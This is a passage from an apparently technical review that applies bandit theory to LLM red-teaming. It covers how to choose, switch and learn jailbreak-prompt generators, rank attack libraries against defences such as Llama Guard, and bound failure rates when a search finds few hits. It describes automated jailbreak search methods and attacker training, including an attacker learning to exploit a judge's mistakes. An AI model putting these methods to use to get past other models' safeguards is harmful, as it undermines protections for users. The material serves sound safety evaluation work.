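The shared cause can also be the topic of the request, and how much it matters depends on the attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that without an attack, the share of unsafe responses ranged from 1.6% for violent crimes to 20.3% for sexual content. With attacks, it ranged only from 14.8% to 22.7% across hazards.

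### Measuring the correlation in a pilot

A tester can't tell from a single generator how much its prompts' hit rates depend on a common cause. After the hidden draw, its results look exactly like independent ones, just as flips of the 70% coin look like flips of any other coin with that rate. Ramdas and colleagues call testing independence against exchangeability in a single sequence "futile", but they developed a test that can detect some departures from exchangeability, such as when each result depends on the one before. A tester can apply it after every query while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm within the chosen limit.

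To measure the correlation, a red team has to compare several generators, or several training runs of the same one. Suppose each sends *m* different prompts and the overall hit rate is μ. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same generator, the variance of the number of hits per generator is

*m*μ(1 − μ) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Suppose 20 generators send 100 prompts each, and 2% of all the prompts are hits. If the prompts were independent, the variance in hits per generator would be 1.96. If the observed variance is 6, the estimate of ρ, the correlation between prompts from the same generator, is (6/1.96 − 1)/99, or 2.1%. If a Beta distribution is fitted to these figures, a new generator has a 21% chance of producing no hits in 200 prompts, compared with 1.8% if the prompts were independent.

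For the 36 combinations that Maple and colleagues tested, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.33 on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation can therefore differ by a factor of four between targets, even with the same attack and the same requests. Hits on a strong target may be too rare for a red team to estimate the correlation there. At an average hit rate of 0.1%, the pilot with 20 generators would produce about two hits. Running it on a weaker target would produce more, but the resulting estimate might not apply to the strong one.

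Tava's three training runs also differ, with attacks succeeding 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2% of the time over the whole of training. Each figure rests on 36,864 attacks, so sampling noise alone can't plausibly explain the differences. They imply a correlation of about 3.5% between the outcomes of attacks from the same run. For estimating the training method's average success rate, 1,000 attacks from one run would then be only about as informative as one attack from each of 28 runs. The attacker isn't necessarily the cause, because the runs also used different training requests and each trained its own defender.

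The number of generators matters more than the number of prompts from each. Monteuuis and colleagues used five independent seeds to measure how much results vary between runs of an attack. If the variation is roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from five runs is 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. With 20 runs, it is 0.58 to 2.1 times the estimate.

If a pilot has several possible common causes, the tester can estimate them together in a regression with a random effect for each. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) describes such a model, with separate effects for prompts and participants. A prompt one standard deviation above average had about 6.8 times the usual odds of success, compared with 1.9 times for a participant one standard deviation above average. A red team could also add a random effect for the generator.

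### When to abandon a generator

Misses on many different prompts are stronger evidence about the generator than repeated misses on one prompt, which are mostly evidence about that prompt. Suppose a generator is equally likely to be good or useless. As in the earliest example, 5% of a good generator's prompts work on 40% of tries and the rest never work. If 50 different prompts all miss, the chance that the generator is good falls from 50% to 27%. If one prompt misses 50 times, it falls only to 49%, because most prompts from a good generator never work.

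When all prompts from a generator share one hit rate, every miss makes the current generator look worse than an untried one. In the Beta example, the expected hit rate after *m* misses is 0.1/(100 + *m*). After 1,000 misses it is 0.009%, one eleventh of what a new generator offers. If the tester is after a first hit and new generators cost nothing, it is best to change generator after every miss. Even a modest number of generators helps:

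| How the tester divides 1,000 queries | Chance of no hits |
|---|---|
| 1 generator, 1,000 prompts | 79% |
| 10 generators, 100 prompts each | 50% |
| 100 generators, 10 prompts each | 38% |
| 1,000 generators, 1 prompt each | 37% |

In practice, a new generator takes work to build or train. The earlier rule for when to repeat a prompt if new ones are expensive then also tells the tester when to keep a generator. In the Beta example, with costs measured in queries, it gives:

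| Cost of a new generator | Misses before switching | Average cost of the first hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 1,480 |
| 100 | 175 | 2,750 |
| 1,000 | 755 | 8,550 |

These figures assume the generators are independent. Two attackers built on the same base model probably share many weaknesses, so switching between them would help less.

Switching doesn't help if the common cause is the target or the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating harmful requests unchanged had a success rate of 100% when the judge looked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model judged the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. A tester can check for such causes by changing one component at a time. If the same prompts work on a weaker target, for example, the generator probably isn't useless. If the judge also passes as safe replies that people have labelled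 harmful, the judge is at fault.

### A known number of hidden types

Not knowing *F* does less damage if the tester knows that prompts come in only a few types. Kalvit and Zeevi (2020), in *From Finite to Countable-Armed Bandits*, studied an endless supply of arms of two types, good and bad. The tester doesn't know the two hit rates, the share of good arms or the type of any arm. Their simplest rule does require the tester to choose a number *δ* no larger than the gap between the two rates:

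1. Draw two new prompts and query each one 2 ln(*n*)/*δ*² times, where *n* is the budget.
2. If their observed hit rates differ by less than *δ*, discard both and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, use the prompt with more hits for the rest of the budget.

The rule tests prompts in pairs because a single prompt with a hit rate of 10% could be the good type or the bad type. If two prompts have clearly different rates, one must be good and the other bad, so the better one has the top rate.

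Regret under this rule grows with the logarithm of the budget, far more slowly than √*n*. With only two types of arm, none is better than a good one, so the tester can stop searching after finding one.

Suppose good prompts hit 60% of the time and bad ones 10%, one prompt in ten is good, and the tester sets *δ* to 0.3. With a budget of 10,000 queries, each prompt gets 205. About 18% of pairs contain one prompt of each type, so the search takes about 2,300 queries on average.

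The rule is impractical for rare failures because it requires at least 227,000 queries per prompt when the two hit rates are 1% and 0.1%. A test designed for small hit rates would need far fewer queries, but still more than 1,000 per prompt, to separate the types reliably.

Kalvit and Zeevi also gave a version for testers who don't know the gap. The tester favours the better prompt of a pair while still comparing the two, and discards the pair once the difference in hits becomes too small to distinguish from chance. In the guarantee for this version, the share of good prompts affects only a term that doesn't grow with the budget.

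Kalvit and Zeevi (2023), in *Complexity Analysis of a Countable-armed Bandit Problem*, showed why it matters that the tester draws new prompts in response to results. If the tester instead decides in advance when to draw them, the regret for large budgets is at least

((1 − *g*)² × gap/*g*) × ln *n*,

where *g* is the share of good prompts and the gap is the difference between the best rate and the next best. With 1% good prompts and a gap of 0.5, that is about 49 ln *n*. They also settled a question from their first paper. In 2020 they had conjectured that regret in the worst case, where the gap can be very small, must grow much faster than √*n*. In 2023 they proved that √*n* is achievable for two types, apart from logarithmic factors.

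The tester still has to know how many types there are. In 2020, Kalvit and Zeevi wrote that it was unclear whether a tester who doesn't know this could keep regret from growing in proportion to the budget. In 2023 they suggested estimating the number in a pilot, which works only if the types are clearly separate. Biroli's measurements point to a continuous range of hit rates among rewordings of one request. Two types better describe a target that always gives the same answer.

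A long run of matching pairs can also be a reason to switch generators. If one prompt in ten were good, 20 matching pairs in a row would occur only about 2% of the time. Either good prompts are much rarer than the tester assumed, or this generator produces only one type of prompt.

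## Using attack families, features and feedback to choose the next prompt

When prompts share a hidden cause, the lower bound on regret still holds, because the tester cannot act on the cause. But the tester can often see how prompts are related. If two prompts use the same tactic or ask about the same topic, a miss with one is a reason to expect a miss with the other.

Using features to choose prompts can beat the bound by a wide margin. Suppose every prompt has a visible score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Either every prompt's hit rate equals its score, or every prompt's hit rate equals one minus its score, and the tester doesn't know which. A tester who ignores the scores faces hit rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and averages at least about 141 misses in 10,000 queries.

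A tester who uses the scores has the generator write 10,000 prompts, which takes no queries, and sends only the highest-scoring one. If it hits, the tester keeps using it. If it misses, the tester switches to the lowest-scoring prompt. Either way, the tester ends up with a prompt that misses about once in 10,000 queries, so the average total is about 1.5 misses.

The proof of the bound is still valid, but its assumptions don't hold in the example. In the proof, each rejected arm adds a miss, whereas in the example one query reveals the hit rates of all the prompts, so the tester can reject nearly all of them without sending them. Real features are much less informative than this score, and the gain depends on what the tester already knows about how prompts are related.

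### Families with a shared hit rate

The strongest assumption is that the tester knows exactly how the hit rates of related prompts depend on each other. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Singh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) divides the arms into known clusters, which in red-teaming would be attack families. Each cluster has one unknown number (or a short list of them), and the tester knows how every arm's reward depends on it. In one of the paper's simulations, each cluster has two arms with hit rates θ and 1 − θ, so pulling either arm gives the same information about both.

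Their rule works as follows:

1. Pull every arm once.
2. For each cluster, find the value of θ that makes all the results from that cluster most likely.
3. Keep every value of θ that is still plausible, with a margin that shrinks as the cluster gets more pulls.
4. Give each arm the highest hit rate it could have under any plausible value.
5. Pull the arm with the highest such rate, and repeat from step 2.

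The regret of ordinary rules grows in proportion to the number of arms times the logarithm of the budget. Singh and colleagues report that the regret of their rule grows with the number of clusters times that logarithm, and they proved that no rule that works well on every such problem can have regret that grows much more slowly. For 1,000 prompts in 10 families, regret would be a hundred times lower, ignoring constants.

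However, the proof requires a margin that grows with the number of arms in the largest cluster. The number of clusters times the size of the largest one is at least the total number of arms, so the proven upper limit still grows with the number of arms. But in simulations with up to 15 arms per cluster, the rule had clearly lower regret than one that ignored the clusters.

A red team would have trouble meeting the other requirements. The rule can't get past step 1 if the supply of prompts is unlimited. It also assumes that every arm gives information about its cluster, which is false if a filter blocks one prompt in a family regardless of how the rest perform. And few testers could write down how one prompt's hit rate determines another's.

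### Families with similar hit rates

A weaker assumption is that hit rates within a family differ by no more than a known width. Gore and Chaporkar (2025), in *Clus-UCB*, use this to rule out poor families faster. If the width is 5 percentage points and a prompt had a hit rate of 30%, each of its relatives would have a hit rate of at least 25%. Misses from the relatives are therefore evidence that the prompt's hit rate is below 30%, though slightly weaker evidence than its own misses.

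Suppose a family has ten prompts that each hit 5% of the time, the best prompt in another family hits 30% of the time, and the budget is 10,000 queries. A tester who ignores the families needs about 46 queries to rule out each poor prompt, or 459 for all ten. A tester who knows the width needs about 62 in total, by the formula from Gore and Chaporkar. The regret from this family falls from about 115 hits to 15.

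Knowing the families does not reduce the paper's lower bound for prompts in the best family, since any of them could still be the best prompt. With an unlimited supply of prompts, the tester still faces the original bandit problem inside that family, but with a narrower distribution of hit rates. If those rates are uniform between 95% and 100%, the threshold formula for general distributions gives a minimum of about 32 misses in 10,000 queries, compared with 141 for the full range from 0 to 1. The minimum still grows with the square root of the budget.

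The tester also needs an accurate width for the best family. Overestimating it only reduces the saving, but underestimating it can make a good prompt look impossible when the other prompts in its family are weak, and regret may then grow in proportion to the budget. Underestimating the width of an inferior family does no harm and can lower regret.

The simpler method of treating each family as a single arm and comparing overall hit rates can miss the best prompt. Gore and Chaporkar simulated one family with hit rates of 67%, 68% and 69% and another with 10%, 20% and 70%. The best prompt is in the second family, but that family averages only 33%, so a tester who compares averages keeps returning to the first. In some other cases, the simpler method worked better than Gore and Chaporkar's own rule.

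### Attacks that succeed on the same requests

Different arms can also give related results within a single round. Gupta, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Correlated Arms*, consider advertisements, where a user who likes one version is more likely to like a similar one. In red-teaming, a round could be one harmful request, and the arms could be different attacks that try to get the model to comply with it.

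The tester needs an upper limit on how often one attack works, given the result of another on the same request. Suppose attack B works on at most 70% of the requests where attack A fails, and on at most 40% of those where A works. If A works 60% of the time, B's overall rate can't exceed 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%. That is below A's rate, so the tester can rule out B from A's results alone. Under the rule from Gupta and colleagues, the expected number of times the tester uses such an attack stays below a fixed limit however large the budget is, while under ordinary rules it grows with the logarithm of the budget.

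A red team could estimate these limits from an earlier test in which it ran every attack on every request. Where data are missing, it can set the limit to 100%, which loses the saving for that pair but causes no errors. Limits from an old target or defence might no longer hold, though, and the team could then rule out an attack that works.

### Prompts as points in a space

A prompt either belongs to a family or doesn't, but similarity between prompts is usually a matter of degree. An embedding represents each prompt as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space where similar prompts lie close together. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, describe the usual assumption that rewards vary smoothly with these numbers. Under this assumption, the results for one prompt are informative about its neighbours.

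To see what this is worth, divide a *d*-dimensional space into cells with sides of length ε and treat each cell as one arm. There are about ε^(−*d*) cells. If hit rates can change by at most about ε within a cell, using a typical prompt from the best cell loses at most about *n*ε hits over the budget. Ruling out each of the other cells loses at most about 1/ε hits. The total is about

*n*ε + ε^(−(*d* + 1)),

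and the best choice of ε gives a regret of about *n*^((*d* + 1)/(*d* + 2)). The table shows the result for 10,000 queries, without constants or logarithms.

| Dimensions | Growth of regret | Regret at *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *n*^(2/3) | 460 |
| 2 | *n*^(3/4) | 1,000 |
| 10 | *n*^(11/12) | 4,600 |
| 20 | *n*^(21/22) | 6,600 |

This guarantee covers the worst case, in which there is a single small region of good prompts and nothing nearby indicates where it is. The guarantee can be worse than the √*n* possible for unrelated prompts with a tail exponent of 1.

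Smoothness helps much more if hit rates fall steadily in every direction from a single peak. The share of prompts within Δ of the top rate is then about Δ^*d*, so the tail exponent is *d*. A tester who ignores the embedding has a regret of at least about *n*^(*d*/(*d* + 1)), by Wang and colleagues' lower bound for unrelated arms. A tester who uses the embedding can start with large cells, discard the poor ones and divide the rest into smaller cells. The number of cells near the peak stays about the same at every cell size, so the regret grows only like √*n*. With three dimensions and a million queries, the regret is about 1,000 instead of 32,000, again ignoring constants.

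But the constants grow quickly with the dimension. In 10 dimensions, halving each side of one cell produces 1,024 smaller cells, and querying each once would use about a tenth of a 10,000-query budget. A red team therefore needs just a few features, all closely related to whether a prompt works.

### Searching down a tree of prompts

Hierarchical Thompson sampling combines families with finer distinctions inside them. Suppose a family's average hit rate is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, so a new prompt from it has an expected hit rate of 10.5%. If ten different prompts from the family all miss, the expected hit rate of the next one falls to 3.0%. If instead the first prompt hits, the expected hit rate of the next one rises to 19.1%. If the prompts were unrelated, it would stay at 10.5% in both cases.

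McKenzie and colleagues use the method to choose practice problems for a language model in training, but the steps would be the same for attack prompts:

1. Group the prompts by their embeddings, then split each group into smaller groups, until each branch of the tree ends in individual prompts.
2. Keep an estimate and a measure of uncertainty for every group and every prompt.
3. Starting at the top, draw a plausible value for each branch and follow the highest one. Repeat until the path reaches a single prompt.
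4. Use that prompt, update its estimate, and then update the groups above it.

The random draws spread the queries among groups that look equally good, but if one group is clearly better, most queries go there. The method assumes that prompts with similar embeddings behave similarly. If the tree puts a good prompt among poor ones, the tester may rarely reach it.

Their version also allows for values that change over time. It multiplies the weight of old evidence by e^(−*s*²), where *s* is the difference between the new result and the current estimate, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the estimate is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight of ten observations. A new result of 0.4 moves the estimate to 0.37, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.22.

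This suits a graded signal based on several answers per prompt, like McKenzie and colleagues'. It would work badly on single queries when hits are rare. With an estimated hit rate of 1% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, a single hit would override the earlier evidence and raise the estimate to almost 100%.

### Scoring 500 candidates before each query

Zymet and colleagues applied features to red-teaming on a large scale. Their system can't score every combination of harmful requests and tactics, so they follow the literature on many-armed bandits and consider a random subset each time. Each trial works as follows:

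1. Draw 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic.
2. Describe each combination by 20 numbers, 10 for the request and 10 for the tactic.
3. Use a small neural network to predict how likely each combination is to hit, and how uncertain that prediction is.
4. Draw a plausible score for each combination from its prediction and choose the highest.
5. Have the attacker model write a prompt from the chosen combination, send it to the target, and train the network on the judge's verdict.

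They compared random combination with two settings of the system, one that explores more and one that mainly exploits what it has learned. Each run had 10,000 trials. The last column gives the average similarity between successful attacks, where 1 means identical embeddings.

| Target and rule | Hits | Distinct requests among the hits | Similarity of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, random | 876 | 864 | 0.26 |
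| Llama-3-70B, exploring | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-70B, exploiting | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-7B, random | 2,521 | 2,408 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B, exploring | 3,626 | 3,021 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B, exploiting | 5,673 | 2,613 | 0.34 |

On Llama-3-70B, the hit rate rose from 8.8% with random combination to 45.0% with the exploiting setting, about five times as many hits. Using features clearly produced more hits than is possible with unrelated arms. The system never reuses a combination that has hit, and one that has missed has a lower expected hit rate than a new one. If combinations were unrelated, no rule could therefore average more hits than random combination does, which is about 876.

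Which setting is better depends on the goal. Exploiting got far more hits in total, but it reused each successful request about four times on Llama-3-70B, and exploring produced hits on more distinct requests for all three targets tested. A red team that wants to fix as many weaknesses as possible might therefore prefer exploring, even though it got only about a third as many hits. Adding more tactics to each instruction had a similar effect. With three tactics instead of one, the exploiting setting got fewer hits on Llama-3.3-70B (3,711 instead of 5,579) but covered more distinct requests (2,725 instead of 1,900).

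The results also support the assumption that nearby prompts behave alike. The network learned faster from embeddings trained to put texts with similar meanings close together than from embeddings without this training. It also learned faster when the embeddings represented each text with 10 numbers instead of 50, as the theory about dimensions suggests. Drawing 1,000 or 1,500 candidates per trial instead of 500 made no measurable difference, so the limit was probably the quality of the predictions rather than the number of candidates.

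Training the network on one target partly helped it against another. After training on Mistral-7B, the exploiting setting hit on 25.4% of trials against Llama-3-70B without further learning, nearly three times the rate for random combination. The exploring setting did slightly better against Llama-3-70B after training on Mistral-7B (18.4%) than while learning on Llama-3-70B itself (15.5%). Mistral-7B produces more hits to learn from, so a red team facing a strong target might save queries by training on a weaker one first.

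Some of the hits may be judge errors. The exploiting setting concentrated on medical and health topics, and a network trained on the judge's verdicts can learn where the judge is too strict as well as where the target is weak. But in a separate test with a different judge, the system succeeded on 93.4% of 400 requests to Llama-3-70B within 150 attempts each, so it had clearly learned something about the target.

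### Choosing between attack styles

A much smaller set of arms is easier to learn about. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten versions of an attacker model, each specialised in one style, such as slang or role play. During a test, a bandit rule picks the style for each attempt based on the target's responses so far. Each style is an arm, and every attempt uses a new prompt.

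Most red-teaming systems combine several improvements, which makes it hard to tell how much the bandit rule adds. Ziakas and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama 3.1 8B, with one attempt per request:

| Attacker | Styles picked at random | Styles picked by the bandit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Without special training | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| With special training | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit rule added 12 percentage points to the untrained attacker but only 3 to the trained one. The test set had 104 requests, so the 3-point gain is just three requests and could easily be chance. After training, the styles may have worked about equally well, so choosing between them would make little difference.

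They also suggest using the rule's choices to diagnose a target, since it should pick the styles to which the target is most vulnerable. But the two bandit rules they tried favoured different styles on three of the four targets for which they report the choices. On GPT-4o, one rule used slang for 46% of attempts, while the other used it for 7% and preferred historical scenarios.

The second rule adds a slowly shrinking margin to each style's observed hit rate. After about 1,000 attempts split evenly between ten styles, the margin is still about 37 percentage points, so that rule had barely begun to separate them. The first rule nearly always uses whichever style is ahead, so an early lucky streak can determine which style it uses most. A red team that wants to find out which style works best would learn more by giving each style the same number of attempts.

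On the commercial models, at least one of ten attempts succeeded for 86% to 98% of requests. The judge in those tests only checked for refusal phrases, which tends to overstate success. With a trained classifier as the judge, the system still succeeded on 85% of a different set of requests on Llama 2 7B within 20 attempts.

### Past success rates after a new defence

A red team with a library of known attacks usually has success rates from earlier tests. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* measures how useful these rates remain. Its library has 30 attacks, with past success rates from 50 requests. On each of 100 new requests, the tester can try up to five attacks, stopping at the first success.

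The study compares four ways of ordering the attacks. One uses past success rates alone. Another has a language model rank the attacks for each request, given those rates and a description of each attack. A third, Thompson sampling, starts from the past rates and updates them after each request. The fourth adds this feedback to the language model's ranking. The table shows how often at least one of five attempts succeeded on GPT-5.2, with no defence and with each of three defences.

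| Ordering | No defence | Backtranslation | SmoothLLM | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 77% | 62% | 51% | 19% |
| Language model's ranking | 79% | 67% | 54% | 28% |
| Thompson sampling | 78% | 62% | 55% | 25% |
| Ranking plus feedback | 80% | 67% | 55% | 35% |

Past success rates are hard to improve on when nothing has changed, and they are much better than no information. Trying the attacks in random order on the undefended model succeeded on only 19% of requests.

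The largest change came with Llama Guard, a separate model that detects harmful text. The attack with the best past record fell out of the top ten, and the seventh-ranked attack became the best. Success with the old order dropped by 58 points. The best of the other methods recovered about 16 of those points with the same 30 attacks, so at least that much of the drop came from using an outdated order. The rest may have occurred because Llama Guard blocks many attacks whatever order they are tried in.

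A tester can correct an old ranking faster when past success rates carry less weight. In this study, they count as only five observations. An attack with a past success rate of 80% starts with an expected rate of 71%, because the formula pulls it slightly towards 50%. After ten misses in a row, the expected rate is 29%. If the past rate counted as 100 observations, the expected rate would still be about 72% after the same ten misses.

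Thompson sampling is also sensitive to the order of the requests. Across five orders, its success rate within five attempts varied by between 2 and 8 percentage points, depending on the model and defence. The ranking with feedback varied by at most 2 points. But on the undefended GPT-5.2, the ranking used about 11,900 tokens per request, several times as many as the attacks themselves, although about 90% of those tokens were in text that the language model had already processed and could reuse.

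None of the four methods uses a failed attempt to reorder the remaining attempts on the same request. The approach of Gupta and colleagues could do that, since a library of 30 attacks is small enough to measure how often both attacks in each pair succeed on the same request.

### Generators that learn during the search

In the systems so far, the tester chooses between instructions or styles, while the generator behind them stays fixed. Some newer systems change the generator itself. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, update an attacker model during the attack on each request. With a budget of 120 prompts per request, it works in 15 rounds:

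1. The attacker writes eight prompts and sends them to the target.
2. Two judges give each response a graded score.
3. A small update makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the highest-scoring ones, including a few kept from earlier rounds.
4. The updated attacker writes the next eight prompts.

The graded scores are essential because all eight prompts usually miss on a hard request, and a judge that only reported hits and misses would give them all the same score. The update also puts most of the weight on the best prompts, because one hit is enough to break a request.

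Hu and colleagues compared this with the same attacker writing 120 prompts without updates. They tested 12 combinations of three starting attackers and four targets. Updating the attacker raised the average share of broken requests from 55.9% to 72.4%, and every combination improved by between 9 and 23 percentage points. In the one combination where they measured prompts needed, the fixed attacker took about 17 times as many to break the same number of requests.

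In the same combination, learning raised success from 49% to 66%, but the gain depended heavily on the settings. The team changed one setting at a time, and each of the eight changes lowered success to between 46% and 56%. For example, using groups of 4 or 40 prompts instead of 8 removed nearly all the gain. The default settings may suit this combination unusually well, but luck is unlikely to explain the overall result because learning also raised success in the other 11 combinations.

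The training scores came partly from the same classifier that decided whether a request counted as broken, so the attacker could have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. When the team rescored some of the responses with an independent judge, the learning attacker still did better.

### When regret becomes negative

The infinite-armed bandit assumes that every new prompt's hit rate is drawn from the same distribution *F*. A generator that learns breaks this assumption. Suppose the original generator's prompts hit 5% of the time on average, and the best of them hit 10%. Over 10,000 queries, a tester who always used a best prompt would expect 1,000 hits. If the generator instead learns for 2,000 queries, still averaging 5%, and its new prompts then average 20%, using a new prompt for every query gives an expected 100 + 1,600 = 1,700 hits. Measured against the best prompts under the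 original *F*, the regret is 1,000 − 1,700 = −700.

The top rate of the original *F* may already account for the improved prompts, because a language model that samples its words at random can usually write almost any text with some tiny probability. Regret is negative only when we measure it against the best prompt that the original generator could realistically produce within the budget.

Measuring regret against the improved generator doesn't solve the problem, because how good that generator becomes depends on which prompts the tester sent earlier, and other choices might have led to a better one. McKenzie and colleagues point out the same feedback in training, where the choice of problems changes what the model can solve next. Hu and colleagues compared against a fixed generator on the same budget, which avoids the need for a top rate.

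Learning also changes when a tester should repeat a prompt. In the example, the best old prompt hits 10% of the time, so repeating it gets more hits than trying new prompts while the generator's average hit rate is below 10%. Once the average passes 10%, new prompts get more hits, even if the tester doesn't know which of them are good.

### Why learning generators lose variety

A generator that learns from hits tends to repeat what worked, as in Tava's experiment. The system from Zymet and colleagues shows a similar effect, although it learns only which instructions to choose. On Mistral-7B, the average similarity between successful attacks rose from 0.26 in the first 500 hits to 0.42 at the end with the exploiting setting, but stayed at about 0.27 with the exploring setting.

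Hong and colleagues explain that when training rewards only hits, the surest way to a high reward is to repeat a few prompts that work. Training usually includes a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Strengthening this penalty preserves variety but makes the attacks work much less often.

Their remedy is to add a reward for prompts that differ from all earlier ones in both wording and meaning. Suppose one idea hits 40% of the time, but the generator has already used it so often that its novelty is 0. Another hits 10% of the time and has a novelty of 0.8. If novelty counts half as much as a hit, the new idea scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, while the old one scores 0.4. The new idea's novelty falls as the generator repeats it, which pushes the generator to try other ideas.

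In tests on several language models, this method produced more varied prompts than training on hits alone, and the prompts drew toxic responses at least as often. Hong and colleagues also tried rewarding variety in the target's responses, but the resulting prompts were much less varied.

Ziakas and colleagues instead keep variety by training a separate attacker for each style. No single attacker can then replace all the others, but the bandit rule can still choose some of them too rarely. The evenness of its choices fell from 0.98 to about 0.66, where 1 means equal use of all ten styles.

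Hu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by resetting the attacker after every request. The attacker can still settle on one idea within a request, but this doesn't affect the next request and is harmless if the tester needs only one hit per request. They suggest carrying the learning over between requests as a next step. This could save queries, but it would also let a narrow approach learned on one request spread to the rest.

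Another safeguard is to reserve a share of the budget for random prompts from the original generator. If a tenth of the 10,000 trials on Llama-3-70B used these prompts, the exploiting setting of Zymet and colleagues would produce about 360 fewer than its 4,500 hits. But the tester would keep sampling topics that the system had stopped choosing, and could estimate the generator's hit rate of 8.8% to within about two percentage points.

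## What a search with few or no hits allows one to claim

Suppose a red team sends 1,000 different prompts from one generator, one query each, and gets no hits. The generator's mean hit rate μ may still be above zero, and the team can work out how far above. A new prompt misses with probability 1 − μ, so *n* independent prompts all miss with probability (1 − μ)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for μ gives

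μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, a team that gets no hits from n prompts can claim with 95% confidence that the mean failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 prompts, that limit is 0.3%. If the true mean were higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would get no hits, which is what "95% confidence" means here. It does not mean that the mean has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%, because that chance also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

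The rule holds for any rate distribution, but only if every query uses a new prompt. A team could also spend 1,000 queries by running ten prompts 100 times each. If each prompt either always produces the failure or never does, the team has then learned about only ten prompts, and the limit is 26%.

A few hits raise the limit without making the result useless, provided the team fixed the number of queries in advance:

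| Hits | 95% upper limit | Limit for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 0.30% |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 0.47% |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 0.63% |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 1.05% |

These limits apply to the failure rate the judge reports. If the judge misses 40% of failures, a limit of 0.3% on the reported rate means a limit of 0.5% on the true rate.

### Correcting the limit for families

Suppose the 1,000 prompts come from 20 attack families, with 50 prompts from each, and the correlation ρ between the results of two prompts in the same family is 0.2. This correlation multiplies the variance of the overall hit rate by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2 = 10.8, by the same formula as for a pilot with several generators. The 1,000 prompts therefore carry about as much information as 1,000/10.8 ≈ 93 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a limit of 3/93, or about 3.2%, instead of 0.3%.

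More prompts from the same families hardly help. With ρ = 0.2:

| Test | Equivalent independent prompts | Limit if there are no hits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 families, 50 prompts each | 93 | 3.2% |
| 20 families, 500 prompts each | 99 | 3.0% |
| 100 families, 10 prompts each | 357 | 0.84% |
| 500 families, 2 prompts each | 833 | 0.36% |

The correction assumes that the families are equally large, independent of each other and a random sample of the families the generator can produce. The last assumption matters most. If the generator can produce only these 20 families, in equal shares, the team has tested all of them and the simple limit of 0.3% holds. The larger limit applies when the claim extends to families nobody tested.

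The calculation also needs a value for ρ, which a test without hits can't provide. If the team has no estimate from a weaker target or an earlier test, it can count each family as a single prompt. This gives a limit of 14% for 20 families, whatever the correlation.

Even when ρ is known, 93 is an approximation, because it matches the variance of the hit rate and not the chance of seeing no hits. If hit rates vary between families according to a Beta distribution, the exact limit is 1.4%. If most families never work and the rest all work equally often, it is 3.1%, the highest limit possible with this correlation. The figure of 3.2% is slightly above this maximum, so a team can report it without knowing the shape of the distribution.

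### Why the hit rate of a search misleads

A search that learns sends more queries where hits seem more likely, so its raw hit rate is a poor guide to how often the target fails on an ordinary prompt. On Llama-3-70B, for example, Zymet and colleagues' exploiting setting hit about five times as often as random combinations did.

People search adaptively too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security startup's public record of safety tests, includes results from public red-teaming competitions. In one set, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which broke a model. Only 1,179 participants had any success. Participants averaged about 1,260 attempts each, so nearly everyone would have succeeded if every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance. Skill, persistence and the reuse of successful attacks all affect the 2.8%, so it isn't the success rate of a typical person or a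 typical prompt.

Adaptive rules also bias the observed hit rates of individual prompts, either upward or downward. Suppose a prompt hits 20% of the time, and the tester queries it a second time only if the first query hits. Its observed hit rate is 0 after an initial miss, 50% after a hit and a miss, and 100% after two hits. The average is 0.2 × 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0.2 × 100% = 12%, below the true 20%, because the tester stops after an initial miss.

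The prompt with the best record tends to have a higher observed hit rate than its true rate. If 100 prompts all hit 5% of the time and each gets 20 queries, the best of them will show a hit rate of about 20% on average. Running new queries with the chosen prompt and counting them separately removes this error.

Stopping at the first hit causes a similar problem. If the true rate is 1% and the first hit comes on query *N*, the obvious estimate is 1/*N*, which averages 4.7%. Stopping at the second hit, on query *M*, and using 1/(*M* − 1) gives the right value on average.

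The simplest protection is a random audit, in which the team draws a separate sample of new prompts from the original generator. The sample's size and selection don't depend on any results. The search can be as adaptive as the team likes, because the team estimates the mean only from the audit.

Reweighting lets the team use the search results as well. If the search draws a prompt with probability *g* and the original generator would have produced it with probability *f*, a hit on that prompt counts as *f*/*g* hits. The expected average of these weighted hits over all queries equals the failure rate under the original generator, even if *g* changes after every query, as long as the search never rules out a prompt that the generator could produce.

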